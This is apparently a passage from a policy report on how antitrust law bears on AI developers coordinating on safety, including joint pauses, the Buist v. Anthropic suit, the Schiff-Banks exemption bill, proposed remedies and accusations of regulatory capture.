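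The Anthropic Institute wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. That statement has the same conditional form, but the FTC would have a much weaker case because it concerns safety rather than price and appeared in an essay calling for a public debate.

**Sharing threat data.** The competition-law risk depends mostly on what the companies tell one another. A new jailbreak has little to do with how they compete, but a warning about what an unreleased model can do might let a rival work out when that model will launch. Felstead notes that access to non-public models raises the same difficulty. Companies can reduce the risk by sending warnings through a third party that removes commercial details, or by limiting them to security staff.

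Acting on the warnings can also create legal risk. If OpenAI tells Anthropic which accounts appear to be copying its models, Anthropic can investigate and decide for itself whether to block them. But if the two agree to cut off a customer who also competes with them, a court might treat the agreement as a boycott.

The main warning about common standards comes from *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). A private American association publishes a model code for electrical wiring, which many states and cities adopt as law with little change. In 1980 its members were about to vote on a proposal to allow plastic pipe for wiring, and the makers of steel pipe stood to lose business. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390.

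The largest steel producer argued that the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protected it because governments would use the code. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose members stood to gain from keeping a competitor out. The Court accepted that private standards can help competition, but only if the procedure for setting them keeps members from biasing the result.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could face the same problem. If its three founders chose a safety test that only closed models can pass, a developer of open-weight models could argue that the founders had written the standard to exclude it. The founders could not claim Noerr-Pennington immunity merely because a state might adopt the standard later. A board with a majority of outsiders, published reasons for its decisions and a right of appeal would make such a case much harder to win.

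Congress has also reduced the legal risk of some joint work. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to research joint ventures and standards organisations, and it limits damages to actual losses for those that notify the authorities. A standards organisation needs open and balanced procedures to qualify, and the law protects the organisation but not its member companies. A joint project to develop tests for dangerous capabilities would probably qualify as research, but Felstead concludes that a pause probably would not, because the law excludes agreements that restrict the sale of products.

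In one version of the coordinated pausing scheme, each developer signs a contract with a shared auditor that can trigger pauses, rather than with its rivals. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend than a direct agreement, particularly if the auditor is independent and the tests leave it little discretion. But if a failed test at Google obliges OpenAI to stop work, the contracts together have the same effect as an agreement between the two companies. Courts can find a conspiracy among competitors that each deal only with the same middleman, if they know the others are joining too.

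An AI company can decide alone to pause development without breaking antitrust rules, because it has made no agreement with anyone. If it promises its competitors that it will pause, a court may treat the agreement as illegal per se, meaning without weighing its benefits.

The features that make the promise believable could also be used in court as evidence of an agreement. Felstead lists these features as commitment, a duty to notify the others, verification and consequences for breaking the deal. The signed commitment would prove the agreement, the notices would be communications between competitors, and the inspection reports would show that the companies carried it out. A $100 million deposit that a company loses if it leaves would resemble a cartel's penalty for members who cheat.

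A lawyer would therefore prefer vague language and no penalties. But a company that fears its rival will skip safety tests needs specific language and penalties, because a promise vague enough to be legally safe may not convince it that the rival will test.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, four consumers filed an antitrust suit, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in a federal court in northern California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of Musk's xAI) of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want to represent a class of customers and ask for triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement. They argue that a slowdown makes paid subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News'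 *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

The plaintiffs allege in their complaint that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they cite no leaked emails or secret meetings. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer, Altman's reply as the acceptance, and Chris Lehane's statement about OpenAI's work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the confirmation.

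Stan describes the companies' remarks about antitrust law as the core of the case. Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a law. The plaintiffs present the first remark as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating and the second as proof of intent. That inference is weak, because careful companies also ask lawyers about legal projects. If courts accepted it, asking for clearer rules would increase a company's legal risk.

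A public exchange between competitors can still support a claim of conspiracy. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all of them and asked each for the same restrictions. They adopted most of the restrictions. The Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy without proof that the distributors had discussed the plan with one another.

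But those distributors had a specific plan to accept. Amodei's essay proposed limits on the rate of progress but did not specify any. Altman agreed with the general idea and promised to give outside evaluators more access, which does not limit output. Musk posted three words of approval. Lehane confirmed work on a standards body, and companies can usually cooperate on standards legally.

The plaintiffs also have to connect the alleged agreement to a loss. When they sued, OpenAI had paused training because of its own security incident, and Anthropic had not announced any delay. The plaintiffs could cite Anthropic's later postponement as evidence that the agreement took effect, but Anthropic could answer that it acted alone. An order against a future slowdown might be easier to win than damages, since it requires only a threatened loss.

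Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs distinguish between the companies agreeing with each other and asking Congress, the White House or an agency for AI rules, which they do not object to. The plaintiffs also do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they probably do not need to, because sincere concern was no defence for the engineers.

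No ruling in the case was public by early December. The claim looks weak so far on the public facts, mainly because nobody has identified what the companies agreed to do. It would be stronger if the companies signed the kind of precise agreement that a real slowdown requires.

### The Schiff-Banks bill

On 23 July, two months before the lawsuit, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would make such agreements legal. Schiff's office presented the bill in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) as a way to fight distillation and other foreign attacks on American AI, but the bill's text also covers joint slowdowns.

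The bill contains two antitrust exemptions, which are provisions that shield specified cooperation between competitors. Under one, companies may exchange information and help one another deal with certain AI security risks. Under the other, they may agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI in order to reduce those risks. The risks include:

- help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons
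- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- AI that escapes human oversight
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates such dangers
- theft or copying by countries such as China.

Before starting a joint slowdown, the companies must send the Justice Department a written notice that describes the risk and the planned restriction. They do not need its approval, and the department must keep the notice secret. The bill does not limit how long a slowdown may last.

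If someone sues, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. The bill allows no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action to serve any other purpose. A market leader that benefits from a freeze could find this difficult to prove. The exemption would give it a defence, but it could still be sued and have to defend its motives in court, probably after handing over internal emails.

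The July bill is more generous to the companies than an earlier version that Representative Bob Latta offered on 18 June in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Latta's version required notice to both the Justice Department and the FTC, and either agency could remove the protection by determining that companies were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July bill leaves out the FTC. If the companies prove their purpose, the Justice Department can stop them only by showing that their slowdown would probably increase AI security risks overall, and it cannot stop them for harming competition, however large the harm.

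The July bill's statement that it permits no price-fixing, boycotts or division of markets applies only to information sharing. Companies that fixed prices as part of a slowdown would probably fail the exclusive-purpose test anyway. Still, a drafter trying to limit abuse would have applied the statement to slowdowns too, where the danger is greater.

Google endorsed the bill. Its lobbyist praised clear rules for sharing threat intelligence and working on standards, but did not mention slowdowns, in the statement published by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026). The bill has gone no further than the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)*. The House version has support from both parties. Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass, at one stage of the negotiations, according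 to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

### The request for an exemption and the replies

AI developers also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a "moat" is an advantage that keeps competitors out. Amodei had publicly asked only for a narrow waiver, and OpenAI had said that its work on standards didn't need one.

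FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had already said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while also lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic, but his remark was the first public sign of how the administration saw Amodei's request.

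Ferguson's concern was reasonable, because regulation can keep newcomers out and an exemption can let the companies already in the market compete less with each other. But a company that really feared an accident might ask for the same two things, a law that binds everyone and permission to coordinate until it passes. Officials can therefore learn more from the terms of the request than from the request itself. A waiver that covers one named danger, ends after six months and lets outsiders see the agreement is much less useful to a cartel than a permanent waiver that lets the agreement stay secret.

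Hanley and Rao (2026) go further than Ferguson. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they call the companies' request "a ruse" and propose a way to organise safety talks until Washington has better leadership.

AI companies already cooperate without an antitrust exemption. Six developers exchange threat data through the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and three companies are planning a standards body. Felstead, who wants more legal protection, concedes that joint testing and incident reports are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. The existing cooperation gives some support to critics of a broad exemption, because companies would have little need for one if they mainly wanted to do more of this work.

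### How much legal doubt holds back

By contrast, Felstead argued in Lawfare, a legal-analysis site, that the mere perception of a possible antitrust case can deter cautious companies from useful work.

The assurance game shows how legal risk could stop companies from agreeing to test their models. Each company is better off by 2 when both test than when neither does. If they need a signed agreement to trust each other, neither will sign when its expected legal cost is more than 2. A 10% chance of losing a case that costs 25 is enough to stop them, because the expected cost is 2.5, even though both think they would probably win.

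There is less evidence that antitrust fears have actually deterred cooperation. Anthropic told a federal agency in 2024 that clearer antitrust guidance would help it decide whether and how to work with other developers on safety standards. This may reflect a real deterrent, but a company that would like an exemption also has a reason to describe the law as a problem. Just Security cites the lack of a coordinated response to distillation as a case of antitrust fears deterring cooperation. But the three largest closed-model developers were sharing information on distillation by April 2026, so legal doubt did not prevent that work, though it may have delayed or narrowed it.

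The best evidence for Felstead's argument would be a safety project that a developer dropped on legal advice. Neither of his papers identifies one, but this is only weak evidence against it, because companies normally keep legal advice secret. He also notes that no developer seems to have asked the Justice Department for its opinion on a safety agreement, though any of them could. He suspects they fear an evasive answer, which would leave them more exposed than before. A simpler explanation is that they had no specific agreement to submit.

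The companies have had to worry about a lawsuit since September. They still talked publicly about common limits, but Amodei's second essay relied on legislation and on steps Anthropic could take alone, neither of which requires an agreement with rivals. Legal caution may explain that choice, and so may the difficulty of getting rivals to agree.

Competition law is probably a small deterrent to research and threat sharing and a large one to a binding pause. Its effect on a pause is hard to measure because the companies might have decided against one for commercial reasons anyway.

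### Possible remedies

The proposals for reducing legal doubt differ mainly in whether they protect companies from private lawsuits.

| Remedy | Protection from private lawsuits | Use for a joint pause | New law needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency guidelines | None | Could explain which test the agencies would apply | No |
| Business review letter | None | Could say whether the Justice Department plans to sue | No |
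| Exemption for threat sharing only | Strong, for sharing | None | Yes |
| Schiff-Banks bill | A defence, if the companies prove their purpose | Allows it after notice | Yes |
| Legal duty to pause | Strong, for complying with the duty | Makes an agreement unnecessary | Yes |

#### Guidelines and review letters

The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines included "safety zones" for cooperation that the agencies would not normally challenge. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research if at least three independent rivals could do comparable work. An effective pause would not have qualified for the research zone, because it would have to include every developer capable of such work.

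The two agencies have since opened a joint public inquiry into new guidelines, and Felstead reports that several submissions asked them to protect safety cooperation between AI developers. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts what the new guidelines should contain, and several wanted the safe harbours restored (*The Prompt*, 2026).

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of experts about AI. The most common answer, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), was that companies need guidance but not an antitrust exemption. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing the *Professional Engineers* case, objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition at all. The Chamber does not name the experts or say how many there were,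 so their answers are a rough indication of professional opinion.

A company with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The department may say that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. A favourable letter states only the department's present intention, and state attorneys general and customers can still sue. Just Security objects that the process often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent threat. It can be faster, though. In March 2020 the department and the Federal Trade Commission promised to answer requests about pandemic cooperation within seven days.

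A letter would suit the standards body well, because its founders could submit draft rules before the body opens. It would help much less with a pause, because a refusal would probably end the plan, and even with approval the companies could still be sued by plaintiffs like those in *Buist*.

#### A narrow exemption

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the usual model for an exemption. It lets private companies exchange information about cyber threats, and help one another deal with them, without breaking antitrust law. The federal antitrust agencies had said in 2014 that such exchanges were unlikely to cause problems, but their statement did not protect companies from private lawsuits, as the Act does.

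An AI version of the 2015 model, limited to sharing information about threats, would be easy to justify. It would protect warnings about jailbreaks, stolen weights and dangerous capabilities, and customers would lose very little. The Schiff-Banks bill goes well beyond that model because it would also let companies limit their output together. Congress could pass the information-sharing part now and attach stricter conditions to the slowdown part. Felstead suggests that any exception for pauses should be transparent, limited in time and open to review, none of which the bill requires.

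ArcaMax reported in June that objections to the government's cybersecurity agency had helped to delay a long-term renewal of the 2015 law that serves as the model.

The Defense Production Act may offer a middle course without a new statute. It lets the president arrange voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives the participants an antitrust defence. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The attorney general would therefore decide whether a slowdown was necessary, whereas the Schiff-Banks bill requires only notice. The companies would also depend on the administration that called their request moat-digging.

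#### Europe

An American exemption would not protect developers in the European Union, where they sell the same models. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which describes a joint pause quite closely. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and it has punished carmakers for jointly holding back technology. An agreement can still be legal if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition. Companies might meet those conditions for common tests, but they would struggle to meet them for an industry-wide pause, which would leave almost no competition in new models. A separate EU regulation exempts some joint research, but it generally covers competitors only if their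 combined market share is no more than 25%, and it does not cover agreements to limit output. Safety measures that the AI Act requires do not raise this problem, because each company has to take them anyway.

#### A legal duty

Congress could also require developers to stop when a model crosses a defined threshold. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. A legal duty would also bind developers that refuse to sign an agreement. An exemption can't do this because it only permits cooperation, so a company that earns more by defecting would still have reason to defect.

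Groups outside the companies also support binding rules. On 16 September, a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Senate leaders to have the government, "not AI companies", set enforceable safety standards, require independent audits, and let states go further (ARI, 2026).

A duty would take longer to create than a review letter, and legislators might choose a threshold that soon becomes outdated. Congress could reduce that problem by letting an agency update the threshold under published rules. Until Congress acts, developers can share threat data, build common tests and pause individually with little antitrust risk. They can also lobby together for the law, including a version that would delay all their models by the same 60 days.

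## Who gains from safety rules: the charge of regulatory capture

Antitrust law lets AI developers lobby together for a safety law even if they want it mainly because it would hurt smaller rivals. Some critics accuse the largest developers of regulatory capture, which means steering regulation towards the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. They think the companies support safety rules because the rules would keep competitors out. Other critics think the companies mostly use their influence to keep the rules weak.

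### How an industry can profit from regulation

The first accusation goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. People now associate the idea of "regulatory capture" with Stigler, although he never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

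Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, limits on substitute products, and help with fixing prices. Control over entry is often worth more than money, because a cash subsidy attracts new firms that then share it. He used this to explain why American oil companies had sought import quotas instead of cash. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year, while $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. His example of a substitute was margarine, which butter producers wanted to suppress. For a company that sells closed AI models, the closest equivalent of margarine is a free open-weight model.

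His main evidence came from the contest between railroads and truckers that later produced the *Noerr* case. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Across the states, the limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads carried freight over longer distances and had less to fear from trucks, and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. But a legislator who only wanted to protect the roads would also consider their quality, so the data do not show that the railroads wrote the rules. An otherwise appreciative essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University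 of Chicago's Stigler Center, listed overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

Stigler also thought politics usually gives small firms more than their size would earn them in the market. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%. The exemptions for companies with lower revenue in American AI laws fit this pattern.

A large firm can also gain from a rule that raises its own costs, if the rule raises its rivals' costs sufficiently more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this with selling below cost to drive a rival out, which loses money at first and may never earn it back. Raising a rival's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rival stays in business, because the rival sells less and the large firm can charge more. Salop and Scheffman noted that a mandatory product standard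 might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the large firm.

In their model, one dominant firm competes with many small ones. It gains if the market price rises by more than its own average cost. If it keeps its output constant, the price rises by

rivals' added cost per unit × (1 − σ)s / [(1 − σ)s + d],

where σ is the dominant firm's market share, s is the percentage by which rivals increase output when the price rises by 1%, and d is the percentage by which demand falls. Suppose that σ is 60%, s is 2 and d is 1. The fraction is then 0.8/1.8, or four-ninths. A rule that adds $9 per customer to the rivals' costs raises the price by $4, and the dominant firm gains as long as the rule costs it less than $4 per customer.

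Safety rules affect prices through the cost of serving one more customer. A yearly safety audit costs about the same however many customers a company has, so it should hardly affect prices. It protects large companies only if it's expensive enough to make smaller ones leave the market or stay out of it.

The model also fits AI imperfectly because no single developer dominates. A barrier to entry would protect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so each would be tempted to let the others campaign for it.

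Yandle points out in *Rethinking Protection of Competition and Competitors* that industries often have help from consumer and environmental groups that don't know the business well enough to see how a rule will affect competition. He calls such an alliance "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists supply a respectable argument, which makes it easier for politicians to give both groups what they want. In AI, the Baptists would be people who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be companies that sell closed models. But one company can be both, and the fact that bootleggers profit from a rule doesn't show whether the Baptists are right.

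### What the thresholds do

Suppose complying with a safety law costs $5 million a year, whatever the company's size. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue.

| Company's yearly revenue | If the law covers everyone | If it exempts companies below $500 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | 10% | Nothing |
| Just over $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Without an exemption, the burden as a share of revenue is 200 times as heavy for the smallest company as for the largest. With one, the burden is heaviest for a company just above the threshold, at 20 times that of the largest. A company just below the threshold also has an odd incentive not to grow, since going from $499 million to $501 million adds $2 million in revenue and $5 million in costs. Mid-sized challengers therefore have more reason to complain than start-ups do.

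The American state laws put their main duties on developers above that $500 million revenue line. They also cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which few small companies could afford. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, such a training run costs at least $139 million, and spending $5 million on compliance adds less than 4% to the cost. At the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, the run costs about $14 million and the same spending adds more than a third. The EU's AI Act also has no revenue test. The charge that safety rules burden small developers therefore has more basis in Europe than in the United States.

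Even when a rule exempts companies below a threshold, it can favor some of the companies above it. If an established developer already spends $4 million on its own safety framework and tests, a law that requires $5 million of such work adds $1 million to its costs, while a newcomer crossing the threshold has to spend the full $5 million. In an interview for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), a former congressional staffer suspected that large companies support some rules because writing their existing practices into law spares them further spending and makes competitors meet the same standard.

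Revenue exemptions also do little for a start-up that builds its product on a large company's open-weight model. If a safety rule stops the large company from publishing its next model, the start-up loses a free input even though it is exempt from the rule.

### Who makes the accusation

The best-known accusation came in October 2025, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also mainly blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he thought was damaging start-ups. California had adopted SB 53 about two weeks earlier, but that law exempts nearly all start-ups, so his complaint makes more sense as an objection to the many other state bills, some of which had no such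 exemption.

In July 2026, the regulatory adviser Eric Miller made a more detailed version of the charge in *Anthropic Armageddon*, a column in the Washington Examiner. He argued that only rich companies could afford the independent tests Amodei wanted, that a ten-person start-up could not cope with complex rules, and that limits on open models would push users of those models towards paid services such as Anthropic's. He compared this to letting the makers of patented drugs design the approval process for generic ones.

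Miller's first two points are weak against Anthropic's own proposal, because its revenue and spending thresholds would exempt almost any ten-person start-up. His point about open models is better, because a test that counts safeguards will fail more open models than closed ones. Miller also objected to chip export controls, which he said had led China to build up its own chip industry. If he is right, the controls are bad policy, but that would not show regulatory capture by Anthropic.

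Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, is more concerned about who writes the rules. He argued in The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be in charge of making AI safe. The article appeared on 15 September, the day OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. Gomez has a commercial interest too, since Cohere sells an alternative to American providers. In June, he had warned that renting AI from foreign providers was a national-security risk, according to Nolan's *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (2026).

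In August 2026, the White House agreed its unpublished testing framework with the largest companies, which gave smaller developers a more specific complaint. Only a handful of companies attended the meeting where officials discussed the framework, a person familiar with the meeting told Nolan. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model for review. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that a rulebook could not protect the public if only technology companies knew what was in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants lighter rules, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

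These critics can be right even if nobody intended to shut small companies out. If customers come to prefer models that the government has reviewed, a company that cannot find out how to get a review is at a disadvantage. Publishing the framework would remove much of that disadvantage and do the large companies little harm, so whether they support publication would be useful evidence of their motives.

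### The replies

Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, also defended Anthropic. Amodei rejected the accusation and stressed what he had in common with Vice President JD Vance, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. This does little to rebut the charge, because a company can agree with the vice president and still profit from a rule that hurts its competitors.

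A better reply to the charge is that Anthropic has asked for rules that would cost it money. Its plan would let an agency block Anthropic's models, and a delay would hurt Anthropic more than Google or Meta. The plan is therefore a poor way to raise those two rivals' costs, though it could still be a good way to raise the costs of open-weight developers. In Salop and Scheffman's model, the dominant firm also accepts higher costs, so a company's willingness to pay is not enough to show good faith.

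A self-interested argument can also be true. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that even rules with real health or safety benefits can harm competition. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective much more easily than small ones can, but few people would abolish drug testing for that reason. The American banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, and their costs led many smaller banks to leave the market.

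A legislator can keep a rule's safety benefit and remove most of the barrier it creates for smaller developers, for example by requiring tests and having a public fund pay for those developers' tests. This would also help reveal companies' motives, since a company that supported the tests but lobbied against the fund would probably be at least partly interested in protection from competition.

The motives of those who allege regulatory capture also deserve scrutiny. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations, because companies make them when it suits their interests. One of their examples is Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose founders later paid for much of the industry's campaign for lighter rules. The firm could still be right about who would gain from a licensing requirement, even though it has an interest in the outcome.

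### The charge that companies weaken the rules

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss describe a second kind of capture, which they call "corrosive", where an industry makes rules weaker than the law intended or the public interest requires. They think most of the capture that has alarmed people in recent decades was of this kind. It is also easier for rivals to pursue together, because deregulation can save every company in an industry money, while a barrier to entry usually helps some companies and hurts others.

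One of the corrosive methods they describe is federal preemption, which officials under President George W. Bush used to cancel stricter state rules. American bank regulators had also used it to stop states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks. The 2026 federal drafts to override state AI laws could also have weakened regulation, depending on how strict the replacement was.

Wei and colleagues' interviews support the second charge more than the first. In January and February 2024 they conducted 17 interviews with policy experts, mostly in the United States, and did not contact anyone at companies that develop general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

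| Channel | How it works | Interviews that named it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Companies shape which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives meet officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies supply the money and computing power for research | 10 |
| Information management | Companies choose what officials find out | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
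| Media capture | Companies influence news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies reward helpful politicians | 4 |
| Information overload | Companies send more material than officials can check | 1 |

Most of these experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it mattered. One said developers did not yet have a big enough business to want protection. That is no longer true of the largest developers. The other said regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model cost a billion dollars. That argument still makes sense for frontier models, but not for cheaper ones.

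The counts show how many interviews named a channel, not how much it changed any law. At the time, most of the experts did not think the industry had captured American AI policy. The ranking may also be out of date for donations, because the two election networks had not yet begun to spend heavily. One expert correctly expected donations to grow. On agenda-setting, several experts worried that companies' own safety policies and the 2023 White House pledge would become the template for regulation. California's law later required companies to publish frameworks much like the ones they already had.

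*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives a general reason to expect regulatory capture. AI changes quickly, companies know much more about it than officials do, and a few companies control most of the resources. Lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the companies.

Researchers can look for this kind of influence directly in written evidence to regulators. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from American federal agencies. They used a language model to extract the sources cited in each comment, and it found between 81% and 90% of the citations in a hand-checked sample. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length, while universities, civil society groups and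 government bodies cited more research and more law. This suggests that companies were not overwhelming regulators with technical references, at least in public comments.

Tran and colleagues conclude only that comments alone do not seem to be a means of capture. They counted citations and did not measure whether officials acted on them. They also cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Wei and colleagues' experts put much more weight on private meetings, which leave no comparable record.

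*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 news articles for signs of industry influence, all from the time of the EU's final negotiations on the AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. It found 249 cases that fitted one of 27 patterns of capture. The most common patterns were claims that regulation stifles innovation and efforts to avoid or reinterpret existing laws on matters such as copyright and privacy. These findings are good evidence of what companies and officials argue in public, but weaker evidence of capture, because a company that makes such a claim may not have changed any policy.

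### OpenAI, Mistral and the EU AI Act

The AI Act offers a better-documented case. In June 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in Time magazine, using documents obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that they should not treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as "high-risk" in themselves. That label would have brought strict duties on transparency, record-keeping and human oversight. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments. Some drafts had pointed towards the stricter approach, but the text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 instead gave developers of such models a separate, shorter list of duties.

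OpenAI was lobbying for lighter treatment in Europe around the time its chief executive was becoming known for asking governments to regulate AI. These positions are compatible, since a company can want one kind of rule and oppose another. But Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

Small companies lobbied too. Two of Wei and colleagues' experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the start-up Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. Other experts described attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold so that the Act would count fewer models as advanced. Start-ups, like large companies, can therefore shape rules to serve their private interests, although most complaints about capture assume that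 start-ups are the victims.

### What would prove capture

Almost every rule makes somebody richer, so a search for winners always succeeds. For this reason Carpenter and Moss set a higher standard of proof, with three parts:

1. Say what the public interest is, in a form that evidence could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

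They compare a motive without other evidence to a murder case in which the victim and his son argued a few days before the killing. The police would reasonably suspect the son, but no court should convict him on the argument alone. Scholars have often been less careful. Many have quoted an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney told a railroad president that the new federal railroad commission could be "of great use to the railroads", but this was one lawyer's prediction and doesn't show what the commission did.

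The first part, defining the public interest, is difficult. In a second article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested using the purposes that Congress writes into a statute as the measure. That works when companies influence an agency that carries out the law, but not when they influence the law itself, as they may have done with AI. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and preventing harm was the only one that most of them mentioned. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* adds that there is no accepted standard for how much bias counts as capture.

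The table applies the three-part standard to California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported before it passed, and to the EU's treatment of general-purpose models, which OpenAI tried to weaken.

| | SB 53 as a barrier to entry | The EU's "high-risk" label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public interest | Fewer catastrophes, without shutting out competitors | Protection of health, safety and rights, without needless cost |
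| Shift in policy | Not shown, since the main duties fall on large developers | Yes, compared with the drafts of 2022 |
| Action by companies | Anthropic's public endorsement | OpenAI's written arguments to officials |
| Intent to harm the public interest | Not shown | Not shown |
| Missing evidence | Private requests to legislators; forecasts of the effect on rivals; a company that stayed out because of the law | Negotiators' reasons for the change; OpenAI's internal view of the stricter rule |

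The charge of regulatory capture against SB 53 fails because the bill exempts newcomers, and a company trying to keep them out would be unlikely to want that. Anthropic also asked for more detailed disclosure than the bill required, and it would have had to provide that detail itself.

A more plausible charge against SB 53 is that AI companies used lobbying to get a weaker law. SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, the bill that OpenAI opposed and the governor vetoed in 2024, so the companies may have gained from the change. But after the veto the governor commissioned a report from outside experts, which recommended greater transparency and may have shaped SB 53 more than the lobbying did. The legislature's drafting records and the governor's correspondence with companies would help show which had more influence.

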